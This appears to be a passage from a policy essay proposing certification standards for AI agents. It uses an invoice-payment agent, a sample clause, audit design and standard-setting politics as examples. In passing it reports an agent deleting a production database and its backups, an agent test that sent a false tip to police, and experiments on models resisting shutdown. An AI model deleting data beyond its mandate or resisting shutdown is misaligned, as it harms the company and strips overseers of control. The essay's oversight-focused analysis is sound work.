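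The standard must first define the unit of assessment, because every other result refers to it. If the certificate identifies the system only as "invoice agent, version 3", the software firm could add a tool the next day and keep the name. The certificate should therefore list each part, its version and who controls it. If a web search runs on the model developer's servers and could change without the firm's knowledge, the certificate has to list it as an outside service that could return anything.

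Nannini and colleagues consider an inventory of the agent's connections the provider's basic task. A list based on design documents will show what the agent is supposed to reach, which may differ from what it can reach. The testers of the Claude models, for example, would have listed no internet connection. An assessor should compare the list with a week of network records and try a few unlisted connections.

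Affected parties are harder to list than systems. The company can name its suppliers and its bank, but not the owner of a website that the agent will find next month. It could list groups, such as "owners of sites that the agent visits", and state what the agent may do to each group. The entry for site owners might be "read public pages; submit no forms". That rule would have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which a list of specific forbidden actions did not.

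#### Grading actions

*What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*, a guide to Singapore's framework, lists the range of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as factors in its risk. Whether an action can be reversed often depends on what else the agent can do. In May an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. Deleting a database is reversible as long as there is a backup, so an assessor who looked only at the agent's permission to delete the database might have rated the risk as moderate. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

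The supplier list raises the same problem. Anyone can undo an edit to it in seconds, but the edit may allow a payment that nobody can recover. The grade should therefore reflect the worst outcome the action makes possible, given the agent's other permissions, and it has to be reassessed when those permissions change.

| Action by the invoice agent | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Reasonable treatment |
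|---|---|---|---|
| Open a public web page | Nothing to undo, though the visit may reveal something | Usually small | Allow and log |
| Draft a payment | Yes | Small until someone sends it | Allow and log |
| Add an account to the supplier list | Yes, until a payment uses it | Loss of later payments | A person decides |
| Pay an approved account within the limits | Only if the recipient cooperates | Up to the limit | Allow, after automatic checks |
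| Send a form to a public authority | Often not | Other people's time, or worse | Block; the job doesn't need it |

#### Stopping the agent and telling people

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls on operators to have a control policy that sets responses to defined situations, and software that carries them out automatically. One reason is that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, as participants in NIST's incident workshop warned, according to MeriTalk. The guidance also calls for a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, The Vanguard USA reports. A standard could turn this into a simple test in which the assessor switches off the monitor and checks whether the payments stop.

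A standard must require a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, points NIST to experiments by Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down. This resistance may not matter much for the invoice agent, because the bank can cancel the key whatever the model does. It matters more if the only way to stop an agent is to send the model a message asking it to stop.

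An assessor can test the channel for outside reports by writing to the published address, posing as a confused website owner, and timing the reply. The standard also needs to set a minimum level of monitoring, such as a daily comparison of the agent's log with the bank's record, because a deadline for telling outsiders about an incident will achieve little if the operator takes months to notice it.

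### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration for the invoice agent and comes from no existing standard. The amounts and times are examples.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | The software that sends the agent's payment orders, its rules, the supplier list and the bank key, in the versions in live use. The clause covers every order under that key, including orders from sub-agents and scheduled jobs. |
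| Limit | The software sends an order only if a named person has approved the account for that supplier, nobody has paid the invoice before, the amount is at most 5,000 euros, and the day's total stays at or below 60,000 euros. It refuses all other orders, and staff handle those invoices. No other software holds the key. The agent's accounts cannot change the supplier list, the rules or the log. |
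| Test | An assessor independent of the company and the software firm connects the software to a test version of the bank's interface and sends it 1,000 forbidden orders without using the model. They include amounts one cent over the limit, repeat orders after a lost connection, and simultaneous orders that together exceed the daily total. The assessor also sends 200 permitted orders, tries to change the list, rules and log with the agent's credentials, and triggers the stop during a payment run. |
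| Pass mark | No forbidden order reaches the bank. All 200 permitted orders do. No attempted change succeeds. No order arrives more than 60 seconds after the stop. The software's log agrees with the bank's record of every order. |
| What voids the result | Any change to the payment software, its rules, the agent's permissions, the key or the bank's interface, and any new tool that can reach the bank or the supplier list. |

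The 200 permitted orders prevent the software from passing by refusing everything. The comparison with the bank's record is meant to reveal orders that reached the bank by another route, and the company can repeat it every day in live use.

A clean result on 1,000 orders is different evidence for ordinary software than for a model, because ordinary software does the same thing each time it gets the same order in the same state. The assessor therefore needs to cover every rule and the awkward combinations, and 50 well-chosen orders could reveal more than 1,000 similar ones. The clause should probably require a list of the cases as well as their number.

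The result remains valid when the model or a skill file changes, which is the clause's main advantage for a company whose agent changes every week. Results under a second clause, on how often the agent reads an account number correctly, would have to expire with every new model.

The clause would have stopped the 4,800-euro payment to the false stationery supplier, because the agent could not have added the fraudster's account to the list. It would not have helped if an employee had phoned the number on the fake website and then approved the account. To prevent that, the company also needs the long-standing practice of calling suppliers on a number already on file.

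### Who could check it?

The software firm could run the test itself, publish the record and declare that its product conforms. Self-declaration is cheap, and it suits the sample clause fairly well because a doubtful customer could repeat the test. The clause as written requires an independent assessor, but a cheaper version for small payments might not. Self-declaration suits claims about the model's judgement much less well. Even the institutes of Singapore and Korea, which had no product to sell, disagreed about which model was the most accurate on one set of tasks.

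An accredited certifier is a separate company whose competence an accreditation body has checked. It has some independence from its client, and it can compare one agent with others. But the client pays the certifier, and the certifier would need people who can attack a payment interface as well as people who can read a risk policy. Many auditors of management systems have had little reason to hire people who can carry out such attacks.

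The October guidance recommends that developers of the most capable models have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. The findings depend on how much access the auditors and evaluators get, and OpenAI restricted METR's access when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. A standard could require that the auditor choose the period and the sample of logs, and that the report list every access request the company refused.

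Government institutes have the skills and can often get access that others can't, but a few hundred specialists cannot examine every company's invoice agent. The institutes might do more good by testing the certifiers. An institute could build an agent with ten deliberate flaws, send it to every certifier and publish how many each one found. Testing laboratories in other fields go through similar exercises.

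The bank can also check part of the clause with little extra work. It already sees every order placed with the key, and it could ask for the test record before issuing a key.

#### Audit laws and the accord

US legal proposals mostly concern the developers of powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier, so a scheme like this depends on the state's willingness to withdraw a designation.

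Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let the public report misconduct and restrict auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. These rules would address the more obvious conflicts of interest, but they would not ensure that auditors are competent.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press describes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies follow it, an outsider will at least review controls that only employees saw before. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company could meet it with an auditor who examines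 procedures and never tries to make an agent exceed its limits.

These measures would also leave most of the sample clause unchecked. The audit of a model's developer could find excellent controls on training even while a software firm that bought access to the model lets its invoice agent edit the supplier list. The firm and its customer would need their own assessment, which the accord does not require.

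#### Does an annual audit suit an agent that changes weekly?

A yearly audit doesn't work if the auditor is supposed to approve the agent. If the agent changes every week, an auditor who tests the current version once a year sees only one of about 52 versions. A faulty tool added the week after the audit could run for almost a year before anyone independent checks it.

An annual audit can still work if it covers how the company handles changes. Each change would trigger the automatic tests whose earlier results it might have invalidated, and the auditor would check once a year that these tests were run. Most companies already keep records of software changes, so the extra cost should be moderate, at least for tests as simple as the one in the sample clause.

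The auditor should then avoid relying on a small sample. Suppose three of the year's 52 changes went live without a test, and the auditor picks ten changes at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the three is

(42 × 41 × 40) / (52 × 51 × 50) ≈ 0.52

so the auditor is slightly more likely than not to miss the problem. Software can compare the complete list of changes with the complete list of test results in a few seconds. It will miss changes that nobody recorded, such as a fact that the agent saved in its own memory, which is why the auditor should also compare the agent's present files and permissions with those in the last recorded version.

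A person should review some changes before the yearly visit, even if the automatic tests pass. For example, adding a payment tool or access to another company's system changes the inventory and the grades, which both depend on human judgement.

### Is it too early?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes agent security as a young field and agents as hard to evaluate. A committee that standardized today's best practice might therefore require a filter or benchmark that turns out to be poor, and companies would have to keep paying for it to stay certified. This is a reasonable concern for any requirement that depends on how models behave. Nobody knows what a good pass mark for resistance to prompt injection would be, and setting one now would mostly reward agents that do well on the attacks chosen for the test.

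The Forum itself draws the opposite conclusion, that the field needs rigorous guidance because it is young. *Agent Security RFI*, another reply to NIST, warns that without mature frameworks, either caution will stall the use of agents or their use will continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Companies are already using agents, and in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that caused harm such as exposed data or disrupted operations, according to IT Brew. The Alliance benefits from such figures because it runs a certification scheme, but even half that share would be a lot.

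The objection also applies to some of the seven requirements more than others. Spending limits and approved payees, for example, are much older than language models, so a standard could set requirements like these now. For the model's behaviour, it could require only that testers report their method in a common form until there is enough evidence to set a pass mark. The committee could also give the text an expiry date, so that a bad choice would lapse unless renewed.

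### Who writes the standard, and does anyone have to follow it?

Consensus is slow partly because many people take part. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April meeting that considered ISO/IEC 42119-8. Some documents, such as NIST's October tenets, were produced faster because they are not standards.

Industry influence is a more serious worry than speed. Pillsbury, a law firm, tells financial institutions that those who engage early may help shape the standards before these affect procurement and supervision. This is good advice for a bank, but the owner of a small website that agents visit sometimes has just as much at stake and has nobody to send to the meetings. The ITU's new group is open to all interested experts, but they will have to travel to Paris and Geneva. Small firms that build agents may also lose out, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on them,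 as the Technology Policy Institute (2026) points out.

Companies that run agents know a great deal about how agents fail, and a standard written without those companies would probably contain requirements that no harness can meet. Paying for some of the missing people to attend is a better remedy than excluding the companies. A committee could also publish which members proposed or opposed each limit, which takes almost no effort.

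Pillsbury notes that NIST's non-binding frameworks often influence supervisors' expectations and regulated companies' purchasing terms. In the invoice example, the bank could require the company to meet the sample clause before issuing it a payment key. The company would then have to comply or keep paying its suppliers by hand.

People who have a contract with an agent's operator can ask for a certificate before the agent affects them. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic, and neither did the firms whose systems ran the malicious package from Mythos 5, so they had no chance to ask. A voluntary standard helps such third parties mainly after the fact, if a court treats it as a measure of reasonable care. Duties towards third parties are therefore the part of the standard that most needs legal backing.

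### Would the limits make agents useless?

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warns that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without doing much for privacy or security. That criticism would be fair for some rules. If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, requiring a person to approve every call would produce 1,000 approval requests a day.

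Grading removes most of that burden, because nearly all of the ten calls only read or compare something. Under the sample clause, staff review new accounts, large invoices and suspected duplicates, which they would want to see anyway. The clause is harder on companies with many one-off suppliers, such as an events agency that pays 40 new people a week, because each new person needs an approval. A draft-only agent may be the better product for such a company.

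The PocketOS case is a reminder that missing limits also cost something. A confirmation before deleting the backups would have taken a few seconds.

### One general standard, or one for each sector?

NIST started with individual sectors when it looked for barriers to adoption. In February it announced listening sessions on sector-specific problems, and Pillsbury lists the subjects as finance, health care and education. Regulators in these fields know which actions do the most damage and, unlike a standards committee, can compel answers. IT Brew reports that David Soto, head of security at Trellix, calls the US government's efforts on agents "barely starting" and would rather see existing rules amended to explain how they apply to agents.

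Sector-specific rules make sense for payments, because banks already have rules on who may authorise an order and could extend them to define what counts as authorisation when software decides. But the invoice agent also reads email and visits websites in every sector, and an agent built for one job may end up doing another. No sector's supervisor would have considered the test behind the false police tip its responsibility.

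A general standard could set the parts that are the same in every sector, such as the inventory, the stop, the direct test of the limits and the events that void a result. Sector bodies would supply the numbers. A hospital whose agent orders medicines could use the sample clause with a maximum dose in place of the 5,000 euro limit, though it would probably want the agent to stop in much less than 60 seconds.
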